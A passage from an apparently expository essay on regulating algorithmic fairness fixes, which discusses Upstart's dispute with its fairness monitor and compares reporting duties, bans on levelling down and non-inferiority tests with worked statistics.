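| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Models 2 and 4 both narrowed the gap for black applicants. The monitor reported that Model 4 would bring every group to at least 0.90, but did not report this for Model 2. Under its standard for acceptable performance, the monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, a partial fix, and rejected Model 4, which would have met the threshold.

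The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. The monitor doubted this because the model overestimated defaults and nobody knew how rejected applicants would have repaid. Upstart's lenders and investors would bear the lower profit and might take their money elsewhere, while Upstart, which earns a fee on each loan, would receive more fees.

### Two ways to test for a loss

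Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how to decide whether a fairer model performed well enough. To see how their approaches differ, suppose both models are tested on the same five sets of loans, and a lower error is better.

| Test set | Existing model's error | Fairer model's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 496 | 6 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
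| 5 | 530 | 536 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The existing model's error varies a lot from set to set, so its average has a standard error of 10 points. The monitor would accept any model whose average error was within one standard error of the existing model's, which here means up to 510, so the fairer model passes. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had already accepted this much uncertainty when it chose the existing model.

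Upstart compared the two models on each set. Sets that are hard for one model are also hard for the other, so most of the variation between sets cancels out. The fairer model was 5 points worse on this test, with a standard error of less than half a point.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether there is a difference. Accepting that results vary around an average does not mean accepting a worse average. The monitor's allowance also shrinks with more testing. It was 10 points with five test results but only about 5 with fifteen, which Model 2's 4.8 points would barely satisfy. More testing could make an acceptable model unacceptable even if its effects on lenders and borrowers stayed the same.

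But a real difference can be too small to matter, and with enough data Upstart could detect a trivial one. Upstart usually requires an improvement of at least 1 point before it updates its model. The monitor also found that differences could shrink over time. It trained simpler versions of an existing model and a fairer one on older loans. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of the five parts of that later data. This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the monitor had used later loans to decide which inputs the fairer model should drop.

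Other lenders avoid the problem by setting an allowable loss in advance. According to Relman Colfax, some reject an alternative model only if a standard accuracy score falls by more than a set amount, such as 5%, so a score of 0.40 could drop to 0.38. Some use the limit they already apply when deciding whether to rebuild an ageing model, which makes it hard for them to argue that a similar loss is too large when the purpose is fairness.

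Upstart argued that its business depended on making the most accurate predictions possible, because its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. It adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but not this one. It had updated its model before the 2022 analysis was finished, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. In its final report, Relman Colfax warned that a company that insists on equal performance will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, because developers have optimised the existing one for the same score used in the comparison. Upstart said its own method could still produce substantial improvements, but the monitor did not validate them.

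### A duty to report several metrics

The simplest addition to a threshold would be a duty to report other results from before and after each fix. For a classifier, these could include selection rates and error rates for each group, with the number of people used to calculate each rate. For a language model, they could include harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and scores on ordinary tasks. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, argue for keeping such measures separate because a single safety score can improve while the qualities it is meant to measure remain uncertain.

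Reporting takes little extra work when the developer already has the data, and it leaves room for judgement. With it, the reviews of Meta's ad system would have shown the fall in reach. It would also help a regulator tell a better hiring model from one that rejects more people.

The weakness of reporting is that nobody has to act on the results. Developers could also choose tests that flatter them, as they could with over-refusal. Small differences may be due to chance, but Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A useful rule would therefore name the tests in advance and require a margin of error for each change. Even then, a long report would give critics many figures to object to and no way to decide which objections should matter.

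### A ban on levelling down

A regulator could also forbid levelling down. This would rule out the fixes that are hardest to defend, and nobody would have to decide how much fairness is worth.

To apply the rule when a fix changes the cut-offs for two groups, an inspector can test for levelling down by restoring the better-off group's old cut-off and checking whether the other group loses anything. In the lung-cancer example, black patients would lose nothing, so the higher cut-off for white patients was levelling down. In an outreach programme with a fixed number of places, the other group would lose places, so the fix would be redistribution.

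This check doesn't work when developers retrain the whole model, because they can't undo half of the change. The inspector would then have to search for another available model that could give the worse-off group the same benefit with less harm to the other group, much like the search for a less discriminatory alternative.

A badly written ban could also block good fixes. The hiring model that ranked applicants better selected 266 people from group A instead of 300, because it no longer overrated some of them. A rule against any fall in a group's selection rate would forbid this fix. A rule about the share of each group's good applicants that the model selects would better serve the ban's purpose, but the employer can measure that share only if it knows how rejected applicants would have performed. A ban would also need exceptions for temporary measures and for removing unfair privileges,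 and developers might try to use those exceptions for other fixes.

### A limit on losses elsewhere

In the third design, the regulator names a few *guarded metrics*, such as accuracy for each group or the share of harmless requests that a chatbot answers, and a fix must not lower any of them by more than a set margin. The monitor's conditions for Upstart partly fit this design. They ruled out any alternative that created a significant new gap for another protected group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another group.

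The test has to allow for chance. Let *p*₁ be the old version's measured accuracy, *p*₂ the new version's, *m* the margin, and *n* the number of independent cases on which the developer tests each version. The new version passes if

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) − 1.645 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*} > −*m*.

The left side is the lower confidence bound on the difference, a cautious estimate of how much worse the new version might be. With the factor of 1.645, a version whose true performance has dropped by the full margin passes about 5% of the time. Medical researchers call this a *non-inferiority test* and use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one.

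The developer has to prove that any loss is small, which is much stricter than a rule against statistically significant losses. Suppose a developer tests each version on 1,000 cases and measured accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. The fall is not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the new version would pass the weaker rule. But the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy is a loss of 4.3 points, so the new version would fail a test that allowed a loss of one point, or even four. Under the weaker rule, a developer could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer cases.

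The strict test is expensive. If both versions are really 90% accurate, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ *m*².

| Margin | Independent cases per version |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,800 |
| 1 point | 11,100 |
| 0.5 points | 44,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. If the new version is really half a point less accurate, which a one-point margin is meant to allow, the developer needs about 45,500 cases per version to have the same chance of passing. Protecting each group separately requires even more cases. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants, a developer sampling at random would need about 111,000 cases per version to get 11,100 from that group.

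Many organisations could not meet this standard in a live trial. Amsterdam's pilot covered nearly 1,600 welfare applications. If the city had divided them equally between two versions that were each 90% accurate, it would have needed a margin of at least about 3.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing.

Developers can use fewer test cases by running both versions on the same ones, as Upstart did. If only one version is right in 4% of cases, and each version is right in half of those, testing for a one-point margin takes only about 2,500 cases in total. This method works well for language models, which can answer the same prompts before and after a fix. The cases still have to be independent, though, and a hundred rewordings of one question add much less information than a hundred different questions. The method works less well for loans or jobs, where the developer sees outcomes only for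 people whom an earlier system accepted.

The regulator also has to prevent small losses from adding up. If each update may lower the score by at most one point, a system that loses 0.9 points in each of ten updates could pass every time and end up 9 points worse. Comparing each new version with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the one just before it, would prevent this.

### The case against guarding everything

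A worthwhile fix is more likely to fail when the regulator guards more metrics. Suppose a fix harms nothing, and a regulator guards ten metrics with independent results. If the developer tests enough cases for an 80% chance of passing each metric, the chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, the developer would need about 24,100 cases per version for each metric instead of 11,100. Related metrics tend to pass or fail together, so the effect would usually be smaller in practice, but a small company might still give up on a harmless fix.

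More data can't help when a fix really does lower one of the metrics. If a regulator had prohibited any drop in the hospital tool's ability to find the most expensive patients, it would have blocked the switch to predicting chronic conditions. That switch was meant to correct the mistake of selecting patients by cost, and it helped the programme reach sicker people.

Regulators create a broader version of this problem when they name many values without ranking them. Bambauer and Zarsky propose that where the law sets no priorities, an algorithm should count as "fair enough" if its developers weighed the conflicting values carefully. This would spare developers from impossible demands, but it would let the company set the priorities, and its interests may differ from those of the people its system affects.

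A regulator can limit the guarded metrics to those that measure serious harm to people, such as missed cancers, and ask developers only to report the rest. It can set wider margins where data are scarce or a small loss does little damage. It can also let a developer exceed a margin if the developer shows that the benefit is much larger than the loss. According to Relman Colfax, some lenders already allow for a drop in accuracy beyond their usual limit if the gain for the affected group is exceptionally large.
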